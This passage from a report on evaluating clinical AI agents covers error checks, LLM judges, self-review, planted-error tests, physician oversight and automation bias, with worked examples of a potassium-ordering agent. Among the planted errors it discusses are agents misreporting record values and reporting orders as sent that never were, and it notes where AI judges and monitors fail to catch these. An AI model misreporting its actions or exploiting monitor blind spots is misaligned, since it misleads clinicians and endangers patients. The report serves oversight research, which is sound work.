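Suppose the rewriting fixes 30 of the 40 detected errors and spoils 8 of the 38 correct actions. The number of wrong actions then falls by 22, from 50 to 28. This is a 44% reduction, although the checks detected 80% of the errors.

The same checks could increase errors in a more accurate agent. If only 10 of its 1,000 actions were wrong, the checks would catch 8 and fix 6. They would also stop about 39 correct actions and spoil 8 of those, for a net benefit of −2. A hospital that upgrades its agent should therefore retest the automatic corrections. It should also weight fixed and spoiled actions by harm, since one spoiled drug order can outweigh several corrected typing errors.

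### Fixed rules and AI judges

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) is the best test of how error checks overlap in an EHR. The study made 416 copies of 193 correct MedAgentBench task runs and planted one error in each copy. A set of fixed rules and six AI judges built on open-weight models then checked every copy.

| Planted error | Caught by rules | Caught by the average judge | Caught by a majority of judges |
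|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Order contradicts the lab result | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required lab check skipped | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Order reported but never sent | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 49% | 35% |
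| All 416 errors | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The rules and the majority of judges together caught 97% of errors, compared with about 96% if they had missed errors independently (1 − 0.29 × 0.13), so they rarely missed the same errors. For every error type except misreported values, at least one of the two caught everything. The 3% that both missed, about 12 errors, must therefore all be misreported values, roughly a fifth of that type.

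Adding more judges helped much less. If six judges each caught 84% of errors and made independent mistakes, a majority vote of at least four would catch about 94%, but the actual majority vote caught 87%. Voting made detection of misreported values worse, because when most judges miss an error, they outvote the few who noticed it.

The judges' accuracy depended heavily on the information they were given. With only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. They did far better when given the agent's tool calls and the EHR's responses. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered detection of misreported values by 18 percentage points. In nine of 40 sampled "safe" verdicts, the judge's explanation stated that the reported value contradicted the record.

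Even MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, an error that a simple dose limit catches every time.

Ghafouri also calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would point to a real error. If 5% of runs did, 63% would. The study can't show how often the rules stop correct actions, because a run counted as correct only if it had already passed them. The tasks were short, and frontier models would probably be better judges than the open models tested.

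### Self-review

Evidence for self-review in medicine is weak. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tested two older OpenAI models, which answered multiple-choice questions and then criticised and revised their answers up to ten times.

| Question set | GPT-4o, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
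| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

After review, GPT-4o had a net gain of about 13 correct answers out of 1,273 on MedQA and a net loss of nine out of 500 on PubMedQA. On each set, the model identified nothing to change in its first answer at least 85% of the time, so most mistakes went uncorrected.

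Part of the problem may be that the model treats the work as its own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors in text from outside. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%. The proposed remedy is to review the work in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it. This takes little effort to try, and it fits with Ghafouri's finding that judges gain nothing from reading the agent's reasoning.

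### NOHARM and the errors nobody wrote down

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than wrong statements because there is no text to check. They also account for most of the danger, according to *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of advice on medical consultations. It uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to Stanford specialists, along with 1,000 variants. For each case, three physicians rated how appropriate each possible action was and how much harm would follow from doing it or leaving it out. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

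In the 2026 version of the study, advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Giving no advice could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than that of even the worst system.

These figures are based on the assumption that someone follows the advice as if it were complete. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader often counted an action as omitted when the advice only implied it. Many omissions also involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might have arranged anyway.

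The study then tested whether AI review reduces harm. It used three leading models in three arrangements: a model revised its own answer, a second model revised the first one's answer, or one model combined several independent answers. It scored the results with a version of F1 that gives more weight to severe errors. Review by a different model scored 2.6 percentage points higher than self-review on average, probably because models from different companies make partly different mistakes. But the choice of final reviewer mattered more. Some teams of models scored lower than the best model alone, and a weak model that reviews a strong one can remove good advice.

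Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem of omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which build up when a hospital acts on every warning from any reviewer.

A fixed rule can catch an omission if it specifies what must be present. For the potassium agent, a rule could require an ECG order within ten minutes of any result above 6.0. Ghafouri's rules caught all 38 skipped laboratory checks in this way, while MedAgentBench's grader passed every one of them. However, someone has to think of each requirement in advance.

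### Reading the record back

Reading the record back can also prevent duplicate orders when a lost confirmation triggers a retry. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested this on small open models. Their software, MedGuard, lists the matching orders before each write. If the response is unclear, it lists them again, treats one new order as a successful write, and tries once more if there is none.

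In 60 tests where the order had gone through but the confirmation had not, one model created 51 duplicate orders with ordinary retries and none with MedGuard. But MedGuard relies on a new order becoming visible immediately. When the researchers briefly hid the new order from the second look, each of the four models tested failed all 60 times. A hospital should therefore measure how long its EHR takes to show a new order, and make the software wait at least that long.

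MedGuard also checks the data that an agent reads, for example by confirming that a result belongs to the right patient. When faults were planted in tasks that the agents could otherwise complete, it raised the rate of safe, complete success by 14 to 47 percentage points across nine model set-ups. In 202 tests that required an action, forbidden changes to the record fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma but rose from 125 to 174 for Llama.

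Evaluators need to measure net benefit as well as count unsafe actions. In a further set of tasks, MedGuard cut Qwen3.5's unsafe results from 12 to zero, but its successes also fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard rescued 50 runs and broke 234, for a net benefit of −184. It seems to have replaced detailed error messages with a vague one, so the agent kept sending invalid requests and never placed the orders.

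In the main comparison of four models, MedGuard increased the number of tool calls but reduced token use by 18% to 37%.

### What checking costs

In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Liu, Carrero and colleagues tested OpenManus, an open-source agent system built on Meta's Llama-4 model. In simulated consultations, the agent questioned a patient, requested test results and named a diagnosis. A separate Llama-4 filter tried to remove invented facts, such as a reply that the patient never gave, before they reached the conversation.

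| 214 simulated consultations | Llama-4 alone | Best OpenManus version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 51.4% | 60.3% |
| Tokens per case | 14,576 | 168,957 |
| Time per case | 32 seconds | 69 seconds |

The agent used nearly 12 times as many tokens, but the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. This count includes tokens for web searches and planning, so it overstates how many checking alone would use. On a set of 862 hard medical questions, OpenManus scored 30.3%, compared with 23.2% for Llama-4. This gain was significant, but OpenManus used about 100 times as many tokens. Newer models would score higher on these tests, but each extra review still adds cost and delay.

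Liu and colleagues report that safeguards dealt with 89.9% of the invented facts. This figure compares the 1,516 inventions by the original system with the 155 that affected a diagnosis in the refined one, so it includes inventions that better instructions kept the refined system from making. The filter itself blocked 73% of inventions in the original system and 83% in the refined one. Some got through and influenced the diagnosis in about a third of cases, but those cases were diagnosed no less accurately than the rest.

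### CHAI's correction metric

CHAI's testing framework includes a metric called "Proportion of Errors Auto-Corrected", but the study it is based on examined mistakes in AI research papers. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that looked for wrong formulas, miscalculations and similar mistakes. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes it flagged (83.2%), and it proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified.

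CHAI notes that the study did not evaluate clinical documentation, so the figures aren't a benchmark for hospitals. Its entry omits that the checker found only 60% of the 90 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues planted in papers. If it fixed those at the reported rate, it would correct about 45% of all mistakes (0.60 × 0.758). A clinical version of the metric should use all errors as its denominator, including those the software missed, and should also count the errors it introduced. Even then, the metric would cover only correction, because fixing a formula doesn't involve actions such as a drug recall.

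### How errors spread between agents

When one agent's output becomes another's input, three things can happen, which *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets out. The receiving agent can pass on an error, correct it, or override a correct answer with a wrong one. If the sender is wrong with probability *e*, the receiver accepts an error with probability *a*, and it spoils a correct answer with probability *o*, then

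receiver's error rate = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *o*

Suppose one agent summarises 1,000 drug charts and gets 50 wrong, and a second agent uses the summaries to write discharge plans. If the second agent repeats 70% of the errors and corrects the rest, 35 remain. If it also makes errors in 2% of the plans based on the 950 correct summaries, it adds 19, so the plans contain 54 errors, four more than the summaries. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes a more general version of this calculation, which measures how each agent responds to bad input and combines the results to predict how the whole system will behave.

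*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs of general-purpose agents and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first visible symptom. In one set of runs, misread data took more steps to produce a visible symptom (8.5) than invented facts did (5), though only ten cases involved misread data. In 90% of one system's failed runs, the run contained evidence that contradicted the error, but the agents never used it. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents correct one another in time.

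An error is harder to repair once it has passed between agents, because each agent may have saved its own copy. If the chart-reading agent wrongly records that a patient takes no potassium tablets, correcting that entry won't change the discharge plan or the letter to the family doctor. Each copied fact should therefore carry a link to its source, so that software can find every document that relied on it.

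### A planted-error test

A hospital can measure detection and repair by planting known errors in a simulated EHR. The test should include obvious faults, such as a timeout, and silent ones, such as a plausible but wrong value. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) evaluates the two separately. The test should also include omissions.

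The evaluator runs each case with and without a planted error. If a check flags 90% of the faulty runs but also 56% of the clean ones, the errors raise its flag rate by only 34 percentage points. The evaluator also makes harmless changes, such as writing 6.40 instead of 6.4, to see whether the check flags differences that don't matter. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) places faults at the interfaces between an agent and its tools or other agents, and records each fault in a separate log that the agent under test doesn't control.

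It also matters whether the agent had a chance to notice the error. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can contain the same error and end the same way even though only one of the agents received information that contradicted it. An agent that ignored the correct drug chart has a different weakness from one that never received it.

The evaluator has to define the start and end points for timing in advance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that restarting a failed program is not the same as recovering the work. A hypothetical test of the potassium agent might begin at 02:12, when the simulated EHR returns the drug chart of the patient in the next bed.

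| Time | What happens | Minutes since the error |
|---|---|---|
| 02:12 | The wrong chart arrives, with no potassium tablets on it | 0 |
| 02:16 | The agent files a note, and a second agent copies it into the morning handover | 4 |
| 02:25 | A simulated nurse gives the patient his next potassium tablet | 13 |
| 02:31 | A rule finds that the patient numbers don't match (detection) | 19 |
| 02:33 | The agent fetches the right chart and drafts the pause (correction) | 21 |
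| 02:36 | It withdraws the note (reversal) | 24 |
| 03:05 | A new potassium result is back, the handover is right, and the doctor has acknowledged the change (full repair) | 53 |

Without the simulated nurse, detecting the error after 19 minutes would look as good as detecting it after ten, even though only the earlier detection would have prevented the dose. The evaluator should report how many errors the system detected before the next irreversible step.

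Like lead time in monitoring, time to detection covers only the errors the system catches. The evaluator should therefore also report the share of all planted errors the system fully repaired within a set time, such as an hour.

A system that catches all 60 planted errors of one type could still miss up to 5% of errors of that type in general. The overall score also depends on the mix of errors the evaluator chose. In Ghafouri's study, misreported values made up 60 of the 416 errors. If they made up half of the errors at a hospital, the share caught by a majority of judges would fall from 87% to about 65%.

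## Error detection by human reviewers

A doctor who reviews an agent's orders approves some wrong ones and rejects some correct ones, as automatic checks do. A hospital can measure both error rates.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying reviewers with signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from her response bias, which is how readily she reports an error when she has some evidence of one.

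Both can be calculated from the share of wrong outputs she stops (*H*, for hits) and the share of right outputs she stops (*F*, for false alarms). The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve:

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

response bias *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A *d′* of zero means the reviewer does no better than chance, and a positive *c* means she leans towards approving. Suppose two doctors each review 1,000 of the potassium agent's orders, 40 of which are wrong, and each approves 950.

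| | Attentive doctor | Inattentive doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong orders stopped | 32 of 40 (80%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Right orders stopped | 18 of 960 (1.9%) | 48 of 960 (5%) |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.9 | 0 |
| Response bias (*c*) | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Wrong orders released | 8 | 38 |

The inattentive doctor has the same approval rate as the attentive one, but her decisions are no better than rejecting every twentieth order without reading it. The hospital can tell the two doctors apart most quickly by re-examining the 50 orders that each rejected. Of the orders the attentive doctor rejected, 64% were wrong, compared with 4% of those the inattentive doctor rejected. To learn which errors the doctors miss, the hospital also needs a second review of approved orders or a set of planted errors.

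Response bias can change while sensitivity stays the same. If the attentive doctor became more suspicious but no better at spotting errors, she might stop 36 of the wrong orders but also nearly 50 correct ones. A hospital that tells its staff to be more careful could get this result and mistake it for better reviewing.

The amount of editing is also an ambiguous measure of draft quality. CHAI includes a metric for it, based on a study in which resident physicians changed 31.5% of the text in AI-written hospital summaries and 44.8% in physician-written ones. The residents were revising towards a set quality standard, so less editing probably meant better drafts, but on a busy ward it could also mean that nobody was reading them.

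### When the reviewer looks

A hospital can have someone review every action before it happens, every action afterwards, a random sample, or only the actions that the system flags. The table compares these options using a hypothetical example of 1,000 actions, 40 of them wrong. In this example, each review takes one minute, reviewers recognise 80% of the wrong actions they see, and half of the wrong actions have already affected the patient by the time someone reviews them afterwards. The system holds 100 flagged actions for review, and 24 of these are wrong.

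| Review | Wrong actions found | Found in time | Clinician time | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before action | 32 | 32 | 17 hours | Errors the reviewer doesn't recognise |
| All, afterwards | 32 | 16 | 17 hours | The same, and harm that has already happened |
| Random 10%, afterwards | 3 | 1 or 2 | 1.7 hours | Most errors |
| Flagged cases, before action | 19 | 19 | 1.7 hours | Errors the system was confident about |

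Reviewing actions before they are carried out stops the most errors, but it also delays the 960 correct actions. Reviewing a random sample directly protects very few people. It is used to estimate the error rate, and it is the only method that can do so fairly with little reviewer effort.

Reviewing flagged cases finds about six times as many errors as reviewing the sample in the same time. But no person reviews 16 of the wrong actions, and the hospital has no way of knowing about them. It should therefore also review a small random sample of the actions that the system did not flag. Utah plans a similar mix for the last phase of its pilot.

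The 80% detection rate in the table is generous. Trials in which doctors saw wrong advice suggest that many would do worse.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

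| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss in the cases with planted errors was about 28 points on the reasoning score. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

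Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

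The AI suggestions in both studies contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, so the results could understate or overstate how well reviewers detect errors in practice. A doctor who sees an error in every second case may well realise that the tool is unreliable, but one who has seen 500 good suggestions in a row has good reason to trust the next.

Some studies of AI in real or more realistic use are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 12 observations (0.2%). But the 0.2% is a share of all observations, including those where the AI was right, so it is a poor measure of how often pathologists switch to the AI's diagnosis when it is wrong.

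*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes that specialists wrote on real patients with and without a chatbot's assessment. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which the researchers take as evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot. That is plausible, but the notes would look just as similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot or independently agreed with it.

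Adding a doctor to a strong AI system doesn't reliably make it more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with AI in either role than with conventional resources, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

### Google's guardrailed AMIE

Google has tested a system designed so that a doctor reviews its work afterward. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. The guardrailed version, g-AMIE, takes the patient's history but may not give the patient individual medical advice. A second agent checks every reply for such advice and can revise it up to three times. g-AMIE then writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A primary care doctor reads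 both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested physician oversight of an AI that interviewed patient actors in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. More experienced doctors reviewed the work without knowing who or what had conducted each interview. Independent physicians then judged the results.

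| Share of the 60 scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

Reviewers' edits to g-AMIE's drafts improved the list of diagnoses in four scenarios and made it worse in 13 (21.7%). Review seems to have helped more when a person wrote the first draft, perhaps because those drafts left more room for improvement.

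Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewers and the independent physicians may have had different ideas of what a good note is for, so some of the 13 may be matters of taste. The reviewers also consistently corrected facts that g-AMIE had invented. But although the approval rate was 93.3%, the independent physicians rated the reviewer's decision favourably in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios, mostly because they thought the notes needed different editing.

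Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, so a doctor with time for 15 consultations could review about 25 cases. This is a useful saving, but review was still far from a quick approval, and the doctors found it mentally demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long. They also depended on the questions g-AMIE had asked. It covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, more than either human group did, but reviewers had no answers to questions about the rest.

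Other services review faster but occupy more staff. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A doctor must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. With g-AMIE, doctors can review when they have time, but the patient has to wait for the answer.

A different version of AMIE has since been used with real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report on 100 adults who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. This version told patients about possible diagnoses itself, while a doctor watched every conversation live over a video call. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation. They made remarks to the patient three times, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

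None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%, by the same calculation as for Utah's clean cases. Live supervision also saves no time, since it occupies one doctor per conversation. The later review was less complete than live supervision. Clinicians were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), they said they hadn't had a chance to read either. Staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's EHR, and connecting the two would probably help.

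*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, February 2026) announced a randomised study with the US provider Included Health. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* later described the study as under way.

### Rare errors

As an agent improves, its reviewers find fewer errors. If 4% of orders are wrong and each takes a minute to review, the attentive doctor catches 32 errors in 1,000 orders, or about one every 31 minutes. If only 0.1% are wrong, she catches about one every 21 hours, and in that time she also stops more than 20 correct orders.

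Some loss of detection is rational even if her attention never wavers. To minimise the total cost of mistakes, a reviewer should stop an order only when the evidence is at least this many times as likely from a wrong order as from a right one:

threshold = (1 − *p*)/*p* × cost of stopping a right order ÷ cost of releasing a wrong one

Here *p* is the share of orders that are wrong. Suppose that releasing a wrong order is 100 times as bad as stopping a right one. When *p* falls from 4% to 0.1%, the threshold rises from 0.24 to about 10. With the same sensitivity (*d′* = 2.9), the ideal reviewer would then catch 75% of wrong orders instead of 97%.

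Patients are still better off with the better agent, because 0.25 wrong orders per 1,000 get through instead of one. But the hospital shouldn't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors after an upgrade. The calculation also leaves out boredom and fatigue, which would presumably lower sensitivity itself.

Reviewers may also lose skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI by practising the work themselves, but AI now does that work. A doctor who has not worked out a potassium plan from scratch for two years may find it harder to notice a bad one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that developers often build these systems to outperform fallible experts, and hospitals then appoint the same experts to oversee them.

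### Hidden steps

Longer tasks are harder to review because the reviewer usually sees only the result, not the steps that led to it. If the potassium agent drafts a sensible order from the wrong patient's drug chart, the approval screen looks the same as it would in a correct case, so even a very attentive doctor has a sensitivity of zero for this error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the ability to detect relevant cues as a precondition for monitoring, and notes that poor interfaces and too little time can prevent detection. Ghafouri's AI judges had the same problem when they saw only an agent's final answer.

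In principle, reviewers could catch an agent's errors by reading its whole trace. But a PhysicianBench task takes about 27 tool calls, and reading them at 20 seconds each would take nine minutes. Doctors may defer to the agent instead, since few will spend that long on a blood test. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias grows as outputs become harder to verify.

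A better approval screen would show only the few facts the order depends on, each with the patient's name, the time and a link to the record. In the example, the doctor would then see another patient's name beside the drug chart.

### Can reviewers stay alert?

Linking claims to sources can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though it seems like a safeguard. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, an agent that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

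Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA's help corrected 110 answers and spoiled 23, out of 736. Its effect on the doctors depended heavily on how they judged the sources:

| | Sources seemed to support CORA | Sources did not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

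The second row is based on only 48 decisions and doesn't prove that the sources misled anyone. A doctor who already found a wrong answer persuasive may have been more inclined to say that its sources supported it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat citations as a safety feature, because the source has to support the claim, and a hurried reader may not be able to tell whether it does.

The evidence that training helps reviewers catch AI errors is weaker than its popularity suggests. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when the AI's advice was wrong. But every participant was trained, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias, although the participants were non-experts doing a simulated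 medical task.

The best evidence for an intervention comes from a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In it, 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. These ratings were the average of three other language models' assessments. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

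The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The light is a second-model check that shows the doctor where to look, so it would miss errors that all the models tend to make. The trial was also an easy test of the light, because half of the recommendations were wrong. If only one in 1,000 were wrong, most red lights would be false alarms, and doctors might learn to ignore them.

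Planted errors could also help by giving reviewers something to find. If a hospital adds 20 wrong orders to 1,000 that contain one real error, the reviewer encounters 21 errors instead of one. None of the trials described here tested whether this keeps people alert over months of work, but it would certainly measure how well they detect errors. On average, the attentive doctor would catch 16 of the 20 planted errors and the inattentive one would catch one. Twenty is enough to tell those two apart but gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate, since catching 16 is compatible with a true rate from 56% to 94%. The EHR must also block planted orders so that any the reviewer misses never reach a patient.

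### Who does the checking?

Healthcare workers expect to do much of this error detection themselves. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The participants expected agents to reduce routine administration and improve coordination, but they also expected more monitoring, verification and exception handling. Mache and colleagues summarise this as automation that "redistributes rather than removes work".

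The participants also expected to hand over actions while remaining responsible for them, and they thought meaningful control would require the right organisational conditions. A doctor who is answerable for 1,000 orders a week but has time to read only 200 carries a risk she can't control.

These are expectations from volunteers, most of whom had probably never worked with an agent, so they can't show how much verification work agents will create. But the review times for g-AMIE suggest that the worry is realistic. People may also underestimate how easily a machine sways them. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of German trainees in general practice, one participant said, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Three others admitted that they had, in some cases, been at risk of being strongly influenced.

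### Must a person approve every action?

The argument for requiring human approval of every action is that some mistakes are irreversible, and human review beforehand is the last chance to prevent them. A later audit cannot help a patient who has already received a fatal overdose. People do sometimes catch errors that machines miss, as when they corrected facts that g-AMIE had invented.

The opposing view is that approval without real checking is worse than openly letting the agent act and auditing the results. The example of the inattentive doctor supports this view, since she stopped only two of 40 wrong orders and held up 48 correct ones. A nurse or pharmacist who sees her signature may also assume that she checked the order, and so look less carefully.

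Audits can prevent more errors than inattentive approval does if someone acts on the findings. Suppose the hospital delegates orders to the AI system and carefully reviews a random 10%. After 10,000 orders, the reviewer has read 1,000 and found about 32 errors. If half of them come from one misread drug code and the developer fixes it, the error rate falls from 40 per 1,000 to 20. That is lower than the 38 per 1,000 that get past an inattentive doctor, but higher than the eight that get past an attentive one. If nobody fixes anything, 40 errors per 1,000 continue to reach patients, slightly more than with inattentive approval.

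In this example, approval prevents more errors than auditing only if reviewers catch more than half of the wrong orders. A hospital can measure this by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Without that measurement, it can only assume that approval works better than auditing or that approval is a formality.

Neither position works as a rule for every action. Reading all 1,000 orders properly takes 17 hours, and if a hospital doesn't provide that time, reviewers will sign orders quickly, whatever its policy. If they have only two hours, they could spend 100 minutes on the 50 orders hardest to undo, at two minutes each, and the remaining 20 minutes on a random sample of the rest.

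## Escalation, logging and incident reporting

Some wrong actions will get past the automatic checks and the reviewers. Whether the same error happens again depends on who hears about it and what they can find out.

Suppose the hospital lets the potassium agent order repeat tests and ECGs without approval. At 21:00 the agent saves a note that the man with kidney disease is in bed 12. At 23:00 a nurse moves him to bed 14, and a woman takes bed 12. When his potassium of 6.4 arrives at 02:10, the agent looks up the patient in bed 12 and orders both tests for her. Her potassium comes back at 4.1. The agent treats this as his repeat result, concludes that the first sample was faulty and closes the case. At 05:40 a nurse reading his chart sees a potassium of 6.4 with no repeat test and no ECG, and calls the doctor.

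The woman has had a needless blood test and ECG. The man has gone three and a half hours without treatment.

### Who needs to know what

| Who | What they need to know | What they can then do |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor, at once | The man's potassium is untreated, the note closing his case is wrong, and the woman's tests were meant for him | Treat him, correct both charts and tell both patients |
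| The hospital committee, within a day or so | What the agent did, under which permission, and whether it has done it before | Restrict the agent and look for other affected patients |
| The developer, as soon as the committee has the records | The steps that led to the wrong patient, the software version and the local settings | Reproduce the fault, fix it and warn other hospitals |
| The regulator, if the product is a medical device | The product and version, the actual and possible harm, and the planned fix | Look for the same fault elsewhere and check that the fix reaches every site |

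In a correct case, the order is for the patient whose result started the work, so the committee can use software to list every case in which the two patients differ. Suppose this search finds three more cases from the past six months, which nobody had reported because an unneeded ECG looks like routine care.

Information also gets lost between these people. Suppose staff report half of the errors they discover, and the committee recognises the agent's part in half of those and forwards 80% of the ones it recognises. The developer then hears about only one in five discovered errors (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). A report of "ECG delayed, patient moved beds" is accurate, but it doesn't mention the agent, so nobody reading it has a reason to call the developer.

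### Three kinds of human intervention

Hospitals often track how frequently people step in while an agent works. CHAI warns against treating every intervention as undesirable in healthcare, and asks evaluators to report three kinds separately:

- Review required by policy, such as a doctor's signature on every order to pause a drug.
- Appropriate escalation, when the agent hands over a case because it is unsafe or uncertain.
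- Rescue after failure, when a person has to correct or finish something that the agent should have managed.

CHAI's metric for telephone scheduling agents counts only rescues as failures. A combined rate hides the distinction, as these invented counts for two agents show.

| Per 1,000 cases | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Review required by policy | 150 | 40 |
| Appropriate escalation | 45 | 60 |
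| Rescue after failure | 5 | 100 |
| All interventions | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

Both agents have an intervention rate of 20%, but staff have to rescue Agent B 20 times as often.

The combined rate can also improve while the agent's work gets worse. Suppose the hospital stops requiring review of Agent A's orders, which eliminates 150 interventions, and rescues double from 5 to 10 because nobody catches the errors early. The combined rate still falls from 20% to 5.5%, which a vendor could present as progress.

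Sorting interventions into the three groups takes judgement. A doctor who changes a dose during a required review has done both a review and a rescue, so the hospital needs a rule. The simplest is to count it as a review and record separately whether it changed anything. CHAI's categories also cover only cases in which somebody intervened, so the wrong-patient order would not have appeared in any of them if the nurse had not opened the man's chart.

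### Missed and needless escalations

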